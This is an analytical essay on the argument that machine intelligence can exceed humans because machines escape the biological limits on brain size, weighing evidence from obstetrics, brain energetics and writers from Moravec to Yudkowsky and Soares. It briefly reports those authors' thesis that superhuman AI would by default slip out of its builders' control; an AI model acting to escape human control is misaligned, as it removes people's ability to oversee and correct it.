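# The argument that machine minds escape the biological limits on brain size, and its critics

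## The argument and its premises

Superintelligence usually means a mind that outperforms the best humans in practically every field. Many of the writers who think machines could reach that level argue from human biology. They say human brains stopped evolving to be larger because a baby's head has to fit through its mother's pelvis, brain tissue uses a lot of energy, and a child takes many years to grow up. They conclude that a machine mind need not stop where the human mind did, because computers don't have these limits. The online essay *Plenty of Room Above Us* argues that human ability is "not a natural plateau" and that evolution left it where it is for accidental reasons, such as the slow firing of neurons and the size of skull that fits through a primate's birth canal.

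Headroom is the distance between human intelligence and the highest level of intelligence that is physically possible. The stopping point is the level at which evolution settled because further gains would, on balance, have reduced the number of offspring. An upper limit is a level that no design could exceed, whatever resources went into it. The argument depends on the difference between a stopping point and an upper limit. The top speed of a cheetah is a poor guide to the top speed of a car, and the size of the human brain may be just as poor a guide to how intelligent a machine could be.

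### The three biological limits

The limit at birth comes from the mother's pelvis. A human newborn has a brain of 350 to 400 cubic centimetres in a head about nine centimetres across, according to Dunsworth, Warrener and colleagues (2012), in *Metabolic hypothesis for human altriciality* (altriciality is helplessness at birth). Walking upright favours a compact pelvis, while a big-brained baby needs a roomy one, a conflict the anthropologist Washburn named the obstetrical dilemma. Walking may not be the only thing that keeps the pelvis narrow, since a wider birth canal also raises the risk of pelvic floor disorders such as prolapse, according to Grunstra, Betti and colleagues (2023), in *There is an obstetrical dilemma*. Among living apes, humans have the tightest fit between head and pelvis, though Torres-Tamayo, Schlager and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative primate analysis shows that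 humans are not unique*, found still tighter fits in squirrel monkeys and bushbabies. However, the pelvis constrains only the newborn's head, and humans are born with less than 30 percent of their adult brain size, against about 40 percent for chimpanzees. So the pelvis can limit the adult brain only indirectly, by pushing growth into infancy and childhood, when other people have to provide the energy for it.

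Energy is the second limit. The adult brain makes up about 2 percent of body weight but uses 20 percent of the body's energy, according to *The restless brain*. *The uniqueness of the human brain* puts the figure for chimpanzees at 9 to 13 percent of resting energy. Mental tasks often add less than 5 percent to the brain's baseline energy use, so nearly all of the energy goes to upkeep, which continues day and night. *Extended parental provisioning and variation in vertebrate brain sizes* describes how starving animals keep supplying the brain while other organs go short. Herculano-Houzel (2011), in *Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron*, estimated glucose use per neuron in six species of rodents and primates and found that it varied by only 40 percent. If energy use per neuron is roughly fixed, doubling the neurons doubles the brain's energy use, and a human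 whose brain takes 20 percent of resting energy would need about a fifth more calories for the whole body.

The brain's share of resting energy is much higher in children, though published figures disagree. Scientific American's *The Physical Limits to Genius* gives 65 percent for newborns. *The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity* repeats an older estimate of 87 percent at birth and 44 percent at age five. In *Metabolic costs and evolutionary implications of human brain development*, Kuzawa, Chugani and colleagues (2014) combined scans of glucose uptake and brain volume, and got 52.5 percent for newborn boys and 59.8 percent for newborn girls, with a later peak of about 66 percent in childhood. Their figures are the better ones to use, because they rest on measured uptake and because a different method puts the peak at nearly the same age. In *Why do humans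 undergo an adiposity rebound?*, Aronoff, Ragin and colleagues (2022), a team that included Kuzawa, measured blood flow to the brain in 42 children and found a peak at 5.6 years, compared with 5.2 in the glucose data.

The time available for growth also limits brain size. Human pregnancy lasts 38 to 40 weeks, but the biologist Portmann estimated that a baby would need 18 to 21 months in the womb to be born as developed as a newborn chimpanzee. After birth, the brain competes with the rest of the body for energy. Kuzawa and colleagues found that the body's growth slows in proportion as the brain's demand for glucose rises, and that weight gain is slowest when the brain's demand peaks in childhood. Their explanation is that the body postpones its own growth to fuel the brain. This evidence comes from averages by age. When Aronoff and colleagues compared children after allowing for age, those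 with more blood flow to the brain were no leaner, though a sample of 42 could easily miss a small effect. Slow growth also means fewer offspring, since parents must feed each child for years. Humans have the longest juvenile dependency of any primate, according to *First Bites*, a paper on infant feeding, and a still larger brain would presumably lengthen it.

### What size means for a neural network

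The argument moves from brains to machines, where "size" has a different meaning. An artificial neural network is a long calculation that turns an input, such as a passage of text, into an output, such as a guess at the next word. The calculation passes through layers of simple units, and each connection between units has an adjustable number, called a parameter, that sets how strongly one unit affects another. A layer that connects each of 1,000 units to each of 1,000 others has a million parameters. When people call a network large, they nearly always mean that it has many parameters.

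Training means showing the network examples and adjusting its parameters so that its guesses improve. The total number of arithmetic operations this takes is the training compute, the other common measure of scale. In a simple design, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition for every token (a word or piece of a word) that the network reads. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as many operations as that. The total is roughly six operations per parameter per token, so training a network of 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. Parameter count and training compute can vary separately, because a developer can train a small network for a very long time or a large one briefly.

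The comparison with brains is loose, because a parameter resembles a synapse, the junction between two neurons, more than it resembles a neuron. But a simple network with twice the parameters needs about twice the arithmetic for each word it produces, much as a brain with twice the neurons needs about twice the glucose. Machines also need energy to keep running, but a parent doesn't have to forage for it.

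### The five premises

Writers rarely set the argument out in full. Stated as premises, it runs:

1. Limits particular to bodies stopped the human brain at its present size.
2. Machines lack those limits.
3. Greater size, or the better designs that greater size permits, keeps bringing more intelligence.
4. No other limit binds soon above the human level.
5. More intelligence brings more ability to get things done.

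The conclusion is that there is large headroom and that machines can use it.

Premise 1 does not depend on any one of the three biological limits. Dunsworth and colleagues argue that the timing of human birth is set not by the pelvis but by the mother's metabolism, with labour beginning when the fetus needs more energy than she can supply. This challenges the birth-canal explanation but not premise 1, because the mother's metabolism is also a bodily limit. The more serious objection to premise 1 is that brains stopped growing because extra ability was no longer very useful. If so, a machine gains little from escaping the bodily limits. A later section covers which explanation fits the evolutionary record.

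Writers usually support premise 2 by listing the advantages computers have over brains. The philosopher Nick Bostrom drew up the best-known list in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), and AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reprints it. Bostrom writes that skull volume and metabolism limit the number of neurons, while computer hardware can grow to fill a warehouse or more. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while a modern processor runs at about two billion cycles a second. Premise 2 is only that machines lack the limits of bodies, and some limits may apply to both. Scientific American reports calculations by the neuroscientist Simon Laughlin and his collaborators that nerve fibres thinner than about 150 to 200 nanometres become too noisy to be useful, because a single protein opening by accident can set off a signal. Transistors run into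 a similar trade-off between noise, energy and size once they shrink far enough, but engineers, unlike evolution, can change materials and start again.

Brain scientists attack premise 3 most directly. It concerns returns to size, meaning how much ability a brain or network gains when it grows and its design stays the same. Bostrom's evidence is that humans have achieved enormously more than chimpanzees with a brain about three and a half times the size and some changes in wiring. He also notes that the sperm whale's brain is five times the size of ours, so volume alone cannot explain the difference. The Scientific American article discusses what would still limit brain size if evolution or surgeons had solved the birth-canal problem. The physicist Vijay Balasubramanian answers that adding brain cells very likely brings diminishing returns. One reason is that a larger brain needs longer nerve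 fibres, and doubling a fibre's width doubles its energy use but speeds up its signals by only about 40 percent.

In Scientific American's *The Limits of Intelligence*, an earlier version of the same article, Laughlin doubts that brain function has any hard limit comparable to the speed of light, but he expects diminishing returns. Premise 3 is compatible with diminishing returns, since it requires only that gains continue. They could still undermine the argument, because if gains shrink fast enough, each further step will cost more than anyone will pay, and much of the possible improvement will be out of reach. It is also uncertain how far the brain evidence applies to machines, since the 40 percent figure describes nerve fibres and machines send signals by other means. Gains might also continue in a second way, because a larger number of neurons or parameters might make possible designs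 that a smaller number could not support. Critics do not rule this out by showing that a scaled-up copy of the same brain gains little.

Both sides have offered more assertion than evidence on premise 4. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) says human abilities are "nowhere near any sort of hard limit", because the brain works under very specific constraints, people and species differ widely in ability, and machines already match or beat humans at tasks such as calculation and game-playing. On the other side, *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) argues that complex systems can have limits that emerge from their own complexity, as with Dunbar's number, the 100 to 250 stable relationships that a human group seems able to sustain. It grants that nothing suggests humans are close to such a limit on intelligence, but adds that there is equally little reason to think the limit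 is far above them. This is a fair complaint about the burden of proof, since showing that bodies limited the brain removes one reason to expect a limit near the human level but does not by itself show that the next limit is far away.

Two more technical objections concern premise 4. Some experts treat the human level as special because of the Church-Turing thesis, which says roughly that a person with unlimited time and paper can compute exactly what an idealised computer can. *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017) reports this view and notes that whether the thesis can be proved is still open. Even if it is true, the thesis doesn't limit speed or memory, so it allows for a machine that does a century of a mathematician's work in an afternoon. The forum post *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* disputes an estimate by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, that the brain computes about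 half a million times less efficiently than thermodynamics allows. It argues that he has misapplied the physics, because synapses do a kind of analogue arithmetic whose minimum energy use is orders of magnitude higher. If the post is right, machines may not get vastly more thinking out of each joule than brains do, but they could still use more joules. *First Bites* estimates that an adult brain needs about 600 kilocalories a day, or about 29 watts, and a large data centre draws more than a million times that. Objections about the cost of chips, memory and electricity also belong under premise 4, since they concern limits that apply to machines but not to bodies.

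Premise 5 connects intelligence to its effects. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* starts with things humans have built, such as Tokyo and the Large Hadron Collider, and attributes them to a loose cluster of mental abilities that includes planning, communicating and cooperating. Two groups of critics dispute this premise. One holds that most of what people can do comes from tools, schooling and other people, so a better brain in the same surroundings would achieve less than its size suggests. The other holds that on many tasks even a much cleverer mind could do little better than a skilled human. Either group could accept the first four premises and still expect modest consequences.

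### Three claims that come apart

Discussions of the argument often treat three claims as one, though each needs different support: that there is room for improvement beyond the human brain, that greater size is the way to achieve it, and that machines will achieve it soon.

The claim that there is headroom above the human level rests mostly on premise 4 and could be true even if the biological explanation were wrong. If the human brain stopped growing for reasons unrelated to pelvis size or calories, a machine that matched human thinking but ran a thousand times faster would still exceed the human level.

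The claim that size is the way to use the headroom is narrower than the claim that the headroom exists, and it depends on a strong reading of premise 3 in which growth produces most of the improvement. The number of computing elements is only one of the ten advantages on Bostrom's list, which also includes speed, reliability, and the ability to copy a mind exactly, edit it, and pool memories between copies. Someone could accept all of these other advantages and still think that simply enlarging networks will disappoint. Evidence about returns to size, whether from brains or from networks, therefore matters a lot for the narrower claim and only a little for whether the headroom exists.

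The five premises contain no rates, costs or dates, so they do not support the word "soon". People who expect fast progress usually add another idea, which Yudkowsky traces to the mathematician I. J. Good. In 1965 Good argued that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpassed every human at such activities could design still better machines. How quickly that would happen depends on how hard each improvement is compared with the last, and on how long building and testing take. *The Singularity May Be Near*, which defends the possibility of such runaway improvement, concedes that whether intelligence can be improved in this way "remains a speculation", and calls this probably the strongest objection it considers.

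## Versions of the argument, from Moravec to Yudkowsky and Soares

The writers who make this argument agree much more on its conclusion than on the reasons for it. Some expect bigger machines to be smarter, while others would say nearly the same thing even if size didn't matter.

### Moravec and raw power

The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote an early version of the argument in an essay at Stanford. In its final form, *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (Moravec, 1978), he estimated in two ways that the computers of the day were a hundred thousand to a million times too slow to match the human nervous system at things it does naturally, such as seeing and hearing.

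Moravec based one estimate on vision. A simple operation on a picture, such as subtracting the local average to bring out detail, took 160 seconds on the PDP-10, the standard computer in AI research. He assumed that the human visual system applies about a thousand such operations to each image and handles ten images a second. Matching those 10,000 operations a second would take 1.6 million PDP-10s, which he reduced to 100,000 because a program need not apply every operation to every part of the picture. He based the other estimate on neurons. If 40 billion neurons can each switch on or off once a millisecond, the brain handles 40 trillion bits a second, against about 8.5 million for the PDP-10. The ratio is nearly five million, which Moravec rounded to "about a million". He admitted that his assumptions were open to attack.

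Moravec expected the cost of computing to fall a hundredfold in five years and tenfold in the next five. By then, a million dollars would buy hardware equal to a human brain, and 15 years later that hardware would cost as much as a pocket calculator. He expected machines to think as well as people by the late 1980s if software kept pace, but they did not.

In the essay, Moravec saw "no reason to assume that human equivalence represents any sort of upper bound", and asked what a really big computer would be like once pocket calculators could out-think people. He argued that evolution has not had the time or space to find the best designs, so physics presumably allows something equivalent to a human being but vastly smaller and more efficient. He did not mention the limits that birth canals or calories place on brain size. He calculated that the brain runs at about a hundred-millionth of the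 energy efficiency that thermodynamics permits. He also compared thinking to flight, where engineers far surpassed birds within a few decades of their first success.

Moravec did discuss larger brains, but in animals. He put killer whales' brains at seven times the size of ours and elephants' at five times, and thought modern humans "perhaps not the most individually intelligent animal on the planet". These sizes are too high. He also says that sperm whales have the world's largest brains, and Bostrom puts those at five times the size of ours, so a killer whale's brain can't be seven times the size. Whales and elephants do show that biology can build larger brains than ours, but they complicate the case for the value of size, since no whale has built a technology. Moravec's explanation was that culture has affected humans more than any other species, which suggests that much of the difference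 comes from something other than brain size.

The essay also describes most of the advantages that later writers list. Moravec imagined a surgeon replacing each clump of a person's brain with a computer simulation of it. The resulting mind could run a thousand times faster, copy itself, merge its memories with those of other people, and examine and improve its own program. None of these abilities requires a larger mind than the patient's original one.

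### McCarthy's reply

John McCarthy, who coined the term artificial intelligence and ran the Stanford laboratory, read an earlier draft and doubted its conclusions. In his *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), he saw no guarantee that the field's current ideas could produce human-level intelligence "with even a billion times the present processing power", a thousand times more than Moravec thought necessary. He also thought that the computers of 1976 could reach human-level intelligence if someone programmed them well enough. Both views imply that the field lacked ideas rather than computing power. McCarthy allowed, however, that the shortest path to artificial intelligence might well include Moravec's million-fold increase.

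McCarthy's best objection uses Moravec's own numbers. If one operation takes 160 seconds and vision needs a thousand of them, a PDP-10 could fully process one picture in 160,000 seconds, or about two days. He pointed out that Moravec had already used several times that much computer time, and that a newer machine would need only 32,000 seconds, or about nine hours. Anyone who knew a brute-force method for vision could therefore demonstrate it on a single picture by waiting. McCarthy called the claim that such methods exist for most AI problems "simply false". Moravec kept the claim in the 1978 version.

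This objection is hard to answer because slow hardware explains why a robot can't steer in real time, but not why nobody could write a program that understood one photograph when given a weekend to run. Moravec's best defence is that researchers find good methods by trying many bad ones, and they can't do this when each trial takes days. His robot-vehicle program needed several minutes of computing for each camera frame, and he complained that many promising ideas would have made it 10 or 100 times slower.

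McCarthy also rejected Moravec's suggestion that neural nets must be a good design because animals have them, arguing that "not every possibility of design is also a possibility of evolution". If so, human engineers can reach designs that evolution never could, which helps the case for headroom.

### Moravec's later numbers

Moravec returned to the comparison in *Mind Children* (1988) and in another book ten years later. In *Power and Presence* (1998), a summary of the later book's third chapter, he estimated that the human retina does as much computation as a computer running 1,000 million instructions per second (MIPS). The brain is about 100,000 times larger than the retina, so he put it at 100 million MIPS. The PDP-10 ran at roughly 1 MIPS, so a million-fold gap in 1978 implied a target of about a million MIPS. The target had risen a hundredfold in twenty years. A personal computer in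 1997 ran at a little over 100 MIPS, so it was still about a million times too slow.

Moravec blamed the slow progress of AI on shrinking budgets for computers. Researchers went from using ten-million-dollar supercomputers in the mid-1960s to ten-thousand-dollar workstations by the late 1980s. Computing power per dollar rose about as fast as budgets fell, so a typical AI program had about 1 MIPS for thirty years, which he compared to the brainpower of an insect.

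Chess was an exception, because large companies paid for special hardware. Chess computers' ratings rose from about 800 in 1956 to over 2,700 in 1997. Moravec credits a handful of good ideas and, above all, a ten-million-fold increase in the number of move sequences they could examine. Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov, had about one-thirtieth of a brain's power by his measure. Moravec thought this supported his estimate, since Kasparov could plausibly apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. But he had no independent measurement of that fraction, so he could have adjusted it to match if Deep Blue had needed a third of a brain's power, or a three-hundredth.

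### From power to bodies

*Plenty of Room Above Us*, by the AI writer Luke Muehlhauser, gives the biological explanation. He denies that human ability is a natural plateau and calls the human level a "minor pit stop" on the way to the highest intelligence that physics allows. He argues that the gap between Einstein and a village idiot is tiny next to the gap between a village idiot and a mouse. This shows that ability can vary enormously across species, but all of the variation he describes lies below the human level, so it doesn't show how far ability could rise above that level.

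Size is only one of the five advantages Muehlhauser lists for machines. The others are faster signals, long chains of sequential steps, more rational reasoning, and the ability to inspect and edit their own methods. The last two are less convincing now. He called Bayesian decision networks, which reason with explicit probabilities, "a leading paradigm in artificial agent design", and such a machine might be easy to inspect. Today's leading systems are neural networks whose methods come from training, and their developers can't simply read those methods off the parameters and rewrite them.

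The neuroscientist Erik Hoel makes a much narrower case in his newsletter, The Intrinsic Perspective. He argues that AI is a threat because artificial networks are free of the limits on biological ones. Brains are limited by energy, by birth, and by having to grow from a list of a few thousand genes, whereas developers can scale artificial networks "up and up, and up" and feed them more and more data. The threat Hoel describes therefore depends on networks continuing to improve as they grow.

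### Bostrom's ten advantages

Bostrom's list, as AI Impacts reprints it, is the most complete. Only two of its ten items, the number of computing elements and storage capacity, are mainly about size. People can hold only four or five chunks of information in working memory, and Bostrom thinks a machine with more room might grasp at a glance relationships that humans have to work through step by step. He warns against comparing human working memory directly with a computer's memory chips. For long-term memory, he cites an estimate that an adult brain stores about a billion bits, roughly a hundredth of what a cheap smartphone holds.

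Two items concern speed. Neurons are so slow that anything the brain does in under a second can take at most about a hundred steps in sequence, so the brain has to do many things at once. Many of the most useful algorithms can't be divided up that way, because each step needs the result of the one before. Signals also travel much faster in machines than along nerve fibres, so a machine mind can spread over more space and still work as one, up to the size of a dwarf planet by Bostrom's calculation.

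Three items come from copying. Software can make as many copies of itself as the hardware will hold, and each copy starts with everything the original knew, whereas a human child has to learn it all from scratch. Identical copies with a common goal would avoid the quarrels and mixed motives that hamper human organisations. Every hour, a billion copies could also pool what they had learned. Bostrom adds that minds can pool memories only if they store them in compatible formats, which the first computer simulations of whole human brains would not do.

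Two items on Bostrom's list come from being able to edit a machine mind. The first is the ease of experiment. In his example, which is about size, a researcher adds neurons to one region of a simulated brain and sees what changes. The second is the ability to add new specialised modules. People see effortlessly because they have dedicated machinery for vision, but they find geometry problems hard because they have none for geometry. A mind with machinery of that quality for engineering or business strategy might find those subjects as easy as people find seeing. The remaining item includes reliability, lifespan and sensors. Transistors make fewer errors than neurons, so a machine would need fewer spare parts to correct mistakes, and it wouldn't tire or decay with age.

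Bostrom does not say how much ability each advantage would bring, and a long list can make a case look stronger than it is. It is also unclear whether copying counts as headroom. A million copies of a good engineer could design things that one engineer couldn't, but no single copy would be cleverer than the original. The answer depends on whether the whole group counts as one mind, and if it does, human organisations already exceed the human level.

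### Yudkowsky on design

Yudkowsky is the best-known defender of the view that machines could pass the human level quickly, but larger brains play a small part in his case. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) says that humans have brains about four times the size of chimpanzees' and that this "tells us very little", because most of the difference between the two species is almost certainly in the brain's algorithms. He reasons that natural selection can change the size of an organ quickly, so if enlarging the brain of *Australopithecus*, an early relative of humans, had been enough to produce a human, evolution would have done it much sooner.

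He is also only partly convinced that the birth canal limits brain size. He accepts that it explains why nobody is born with a head three times the normal size. But some people have larger heads than average and their mothers survive, and Neanderthals may have had larger brains than modern humans, so he doubts that our heads are already at this limit. He does infer from the growth of our ancestors' brains that the benefits of extra size once outweighed the drawbacks.

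Yudkowsky's reasons for expecting room for improvement beyond the human level concern how well people think. Most people can't multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads. They play chess with visual systems that evolved to spot tigers, and write programs with brains that evolved to make bows and arrows. He also knows of no reason why building intelligence should suddenly become harder just past the human level. The multiplication example is the weakest. A pocket calculator multiplies far better than any person and is not intelligent, so the example shows that brains are poor at arithmetic but doesn't show how close they are to the best possible design for science or strategy. Yudkowsky grants that people waste less of their brainpower on some problems than on others, and gives chess as an example. The lack of a known reason for a limit is better support, but like Moravec's remark about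 upper bounds, it does not show how far away the next limit is.

Taken together, Yudkowsky's judgements put the quality of a mind's design first, its size and speed second, and the number of minds last. Some of the evidence that design matters more than hardware comes from chess. Deep Blue was rated around 2,700 and ran at 11.8 billion floating-point operations a second. A later program, Deep Rybka 3, reached 3,202 on an ordinary processor running at 2.4 billion. The ratings come from different sets of opponents, so the gap is only approximate. The comparison probably understates Yudkowsky's point, because most of Deep Blue's power was in special chess chips that a count of floating-point operations leaves out. Moravec valued those chips at 3 million MIPS and the machine's general-purpose part at only a thousand. Chess does not settle the matter in favour of design, since Moravec gives most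 of the credit for the forty years of progress before Deep Blue to the growth in search, though he and Yudkowsky can both be right about the periods they describe.

Yudkowsky gives less weight to speed than other writers do. He points out that no species became dominant by having the fastest neurons, and says that "sped-up humans would not constitute superintelligences". He still thinks speed is valuable, because many discoveries depend on earlier ones. Nobody could have invented the jet plane at the same time as the internal combustion engine. A chip company can't develop its next products twice as fast by hiring twice as many researchers, but it might if its researchers thought twice as fast.

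Yudkowsky doubts that adding more minds helps much. In 1999 Kasparov played a game of chess over the internet against a team that anyone could join. More than 50,000 people took part at least once, about 5,000 voted on a typical move, and Kasparov won after 62 moves. Yudkowsky concluded that 5,000 brains with perhaps 10¹⁸ synapses between them had lost to one brain with 10¹⁴, because the players could share their thinking only through speech and text. This suggests that one large, well-connected mind is worth more than many small ones with the same total hardware. But Kasparov had been reading the team's discussions during the game, and Yudkowsky adds in a footnote that this weakens the evidence "substantially". His other example is science, which he thinks has not sped up much since 1970 despite a great increase in the number of scientists, though he concedes that the problems may have become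 harder.

Yudkowsky claims to know "relatively little" about size itself. Software improvements have usually brought AI larger gains than hardware improvements, but he thinks the two help each other. A better method gets more out of each extra processor, and a program on a very small machine may perform so badly that improving it isn't worth the trouble. He therefore doesn't rule out that just running a promising design on vastly more hardware could set off rapid self-improvement. He wrote this several years before developers began reporting steady gains from making language models larger, which a later section covers.

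Yudkowsky also takes seriously an objection that would undermine the comparison with chimpanzees. Humans may have gained so much because they crossed a threshold that a species can cross only once. Language and writing let knowledge accumulate across generations, and a species that already has them can't gain them again. Or perhaps humans crossed a threshold of generality, above which a mind can understand anything that can be understood. Yudkowsky thinks the argument from language and writing is stronger. He answers that humans may be barely over these thresholds, since many people never manage to learn linear algebra and nobody can copy a skill directly into another person's head. He is "extremely skeptical" that all the big thresholds are behind us. His answer shows that further gains are possible, but not that they would be as large as the one that separated us from chimpanzees. He also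 admits that growth records can't easily confirm or refute claims about thresholds.

### The 2025 restatement

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, restated the case in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), the book's thesis is that people who build superhuman AI will by default lose control of it. The first chapter lists reasons why human brains are nowhere near the limits of physical possibility. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, from the book's supplement, adds that machines could get near the limits on every item in the list.

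Yudkowsky and Soares develop the example of speed most fully. Transistors switch billions of times a second, while the fastest neurons fire about a hundred times. From this, the two conclude that a machine mind could think at least 10,000 times faster than ours, even if imitating one neural signal takes many steps. They add that physics permits minds that never need sleep or food, copy themselves and trade experiences, and that the quality of thinking could improve as well. They don't mention any gain from making a mind bigger in this passage, although Muehlhauser and Bostrom both do.

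This argument avoids most of the dispute over why the human brain stopped growing. But physical limits determine only what could exist, and a design that physics permits may still be impossible to find. McCarthy's 1976 objection applies again, because a transistor's speed is useful for thinking only to someone who knows which operations to run on it. The authors acknowledge this when they say that computers outpace people soon after people work out how to make them do "the right sort of computations".

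Yudkowsky and Soares then argue that even modest advantages can be decisive. They point out that the Spanish conquistadors defeated larger societies without any significant difference in brain size or design. This supports the claim that small leads in technology and planning can bring great power, but it also supports critics who say that tools and institutions matter more than brains.

### What each version needs from size

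Suppose that enlarging a brain or network without changing its design added very little to its ability. Hoel's case would fail, since it rests entirely on machines' freedom to grow. Moravec's would be weakened, but he measures power in operations per second, which a builder can also raise by making a machine faster. He would lose the "really big computer" but keep the fast mind, the copies and the self-editing. Muehlhauser would lose one of his five advantages, and Bostrom two of his ten. Yudkowsky would keep his main argument but lose the possibility of setting off rapid improvement with hardware alone. The 2025 restatement would hardly change.

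Versions of the argument that can do without size need some other advantage. Speed and copying depend least on new discoveries, because they would apply to any human-level mind that ran on a computer. But Yudkowsky himself holds that a fast human is not a superintelligence and that large numbers of minds add disappointingly little. These versions therefore depend mostly on better design. Nobody can yet describe the design that would replace ours, so for now the case for better design rests mainly on the flaws in human thinking and the crudeness of evolution as a design process.

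## Whether evolution stopped short of the maximum

Premise 1 is that limits particular to bodies stopped the human brain at its present size. Nobody can test this directly, because that would require giving our ancestors unlimited food and easy births for a million years and seeing how large their brains became. Researchers instead rely on the logic of natural selection and on evidence from fossils, genes and measurements of pregnant women.

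### How selection settles on a size

A body that uses energy for its brain can't use the same energy for muscle, pregnancy or fighting infection, and natural selection favours whichever use leaves more descendants. Yudkowsky explains the result in terms of investment. If an extra calorie for the immune system brought more surviving offspring than an extra calorie for the brain, individuals whose bodies moved energy from brain to immunity would leave more descendants, and the species would shift that way. Each shift reduces the gain from the next, until an extra calorie brings the same number of surviving offspring wherever it goes. Brain size then stops increasing, even if a larger brain would be cleverer.

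Yudkowsky infers from the growth of our ancestors' brains that extra thinking was still bringing extra offspring. He imagines a mutation that lets the brain do the same thinking on 19 percent of the body's energy instead of 20. If extra thinking were worth little, the brain should shrink and the saved energy should go to the rest of the body, much as a household with well-lit rooms spends less when it buys more efficient bulbs. The brain should also shrink if some part that limits the rest is very hard to enlarge. Our ancestors' brains grew instead, while their design was presumably improving, so Yudkowsky concludes that better design made extra brain tissue more valuable. Economists call the equivalent effect in lighting the Jevons paradox, in which cheaper light leads people to spend more on light in total. He concedes that one can learn very little from this argument about how large the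 returns were.

The limits discussed so far are trade-offs, in which brains grow over evolutionary time until the drawbacks of more tissue outweigh its benefits. The birth canal is closer to a fixed limit, because a head slightly too large for it can kill both mother and child. The difference matters for the argument about machines. If a trade-off stopped brain growth, the benefits of the last tissue added only about matched its drawbacks. A fixed limit could have stopped growth while the benefits were still far greater than the drawbacks, in which case larger brains might have brought large gains.

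### A toy model

A small model shows how much depends on the returns to size. Let N be the size of a brain and A(N) the ability it gives. Let b be the number of offspring that each unit of ability brings, and c the number that each unit of size costs. The net benefit of a brain is then

b × A(N) − c × N

and selection pushes N towards the value that makes this as large as possible. At that value, one more unit of size adds just enough ability to pay for itself. Now suppose that a machine's builder pays a thousandth as much for each unit of size and values ability as highly as before.

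If ability is the natural logarithm of size N, one more unit of size adds about 1/N to ability, so the best size is b/c. Cutting c a thousandfold makes the best size 1,000 times larger, but this adds only 6.9 units of ability, the natural logarithm of 1,000, whatever the starting size. A 3.5-fold increase in size, roughly the difference between chimpanzee and human brains, adds 1.25 units, so the thousandfold cut in c adds about 5.5 times as much ability.

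If ability is the square root of size, the best size is (b/2c)². The same 1,000-fold cut in cost then makes the best size a million times larger and ability 1,000 times greater. If ability instead levels off below a ceiling, for example as 1 − 1/N, the best size is the square root of b/c, and the cut makes it only about 32 times larger. A brain that began at 90 percent of the ceiling would end at 99.7 percent.

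| How ability depends on size | Best size after the cost falls 1,000-fold | Gain in ability, compared with the previous 3.5-fold increase in size |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithm of size | 1,000 times the old size | 5.5 times |
| Square root of size | 1,000,000 times the old size | about 2,100 times |
| Levels off, starting at 90 percent of a ceiling | 32 times the old size | 0.4 times |

A biologist who knew only a brain's size and energy use could not tell these three cases apart. Removing a limit therefore doesn't show how much ability it held back. That depends on the returns to size, which researchers have measured for artificial networks but not for brains of a fixed design. If size is what separates us from chimpanzees, even logarithmic returns would allow a remarkable gain, equal to 5.5 more steps like the one from chimpanzees to humans. If most of the separation came from design, as Yudkowsky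 thinks, each step would add much less.

He does think the fossil record rules out theories in which each equal step in intelligence needs exponentially more hardware, because going from *Australopithecus* to modern humans did not take a hundredfold increase in brain size. But his claim covers the combined effect of size and design, both of which changed over those five million years. Intelligence could still grow only logarithmically with brain size when design is held fixed, because better design could have produced the rest of the gain.

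The model also leaves the absolute sizes of b and c unknown. With the logarithm, the best brain size depends only on their ratio, so a brain of a given size might have large benefits and large drawbacks, or small benefits and small drawbacks. Premise 1 assumes that the drawbacks were large. The evidence for this comes mainly from research on birth and pregnancy.

### The pelvis or the mother's metabolism

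Dunsworth and colleagues, who think the mother's metabolism sets the time of birth, first asked whether human babies are born early. Human pregnancy is 37 days longer than they would expect for a primate of the mother's size, and a newborn human's brain is 47 percent larger than a newborn gorilla's. They calculated that a human baby born with 40 percent of its adult brain size, as a chimpanzee is, would have a brain of 640 cubic centimetres and a head 11 to 12 centimetres across. The mother's pelvis would have to be about three centimetres wider at the inlet, and some women today have pelvises that wide. In a study of 15 men and women, hip width did not predict the load on the hip muscles in walking and running. If Dunsworth and colleagues are right, the pelvis was never much of a limit on brain size, because selection could have widened it with little disadvantage.

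Grunstra and colleagues dispute the claim that wider hips require no extra energy. They reanalysed 348 trials of a computer model of the muscles and skeletons of 23 women, and found that the hip muscles used more energy in women with wider hips. The effect fell to about a third of its size once they allowed for body mass, height and speed, but it remained statistically significant. They also point out that one of the studies that found no extra energy use had tested only recreational runners, a group unlikely to include women whose hips made running difficult.

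The metabolic explanation, which assumes that a mother can sustain at most about 2.1 times her resting energy use before pregnancy, also has problems. In *Take it to the limit*, Cordey, Webb and Haeusler (2023) traced that ceiling to one study of 12 British women and pooled 12 studies with 303 women from eight countries. In four of the studies, average energy use passed the ceiling by the 36th week, and across all of them it kept rising until birth. Places where pregnancy took more energy did not have correspondingly different birth times. They also calculated that a fetus would have to weigh 4.9 kilograms at 40 weeks for its needs to reach the ceiling, which is far heavier than most newborns. Webb and Haeusler also co-wrote the paper by Grunstra and colleagues, so the two replies come from overlapping groups.

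Both sides can use twins as evidence. *Maternal-fetal conflict and the timing of birth* reports that pregnancies get shorter and babies lighter, in step, as the number of babies goes from one to four. Labour can therefore begin well before a baby is too big for the birth canal, which suggests that energy matters. Cordey and colleagues take multiple births as a sign of spare capacity, since a mother who can feed two fetuses is unlikely to be at her limit with one. *An evolutionary genomic perspective on preterm birth, genome editing, and pregnancy* treats the mother's metabolism and pelvis as joint constraints on the timing of birth. That reading is reasonable, but nobody has shown how much each constraint contributes.

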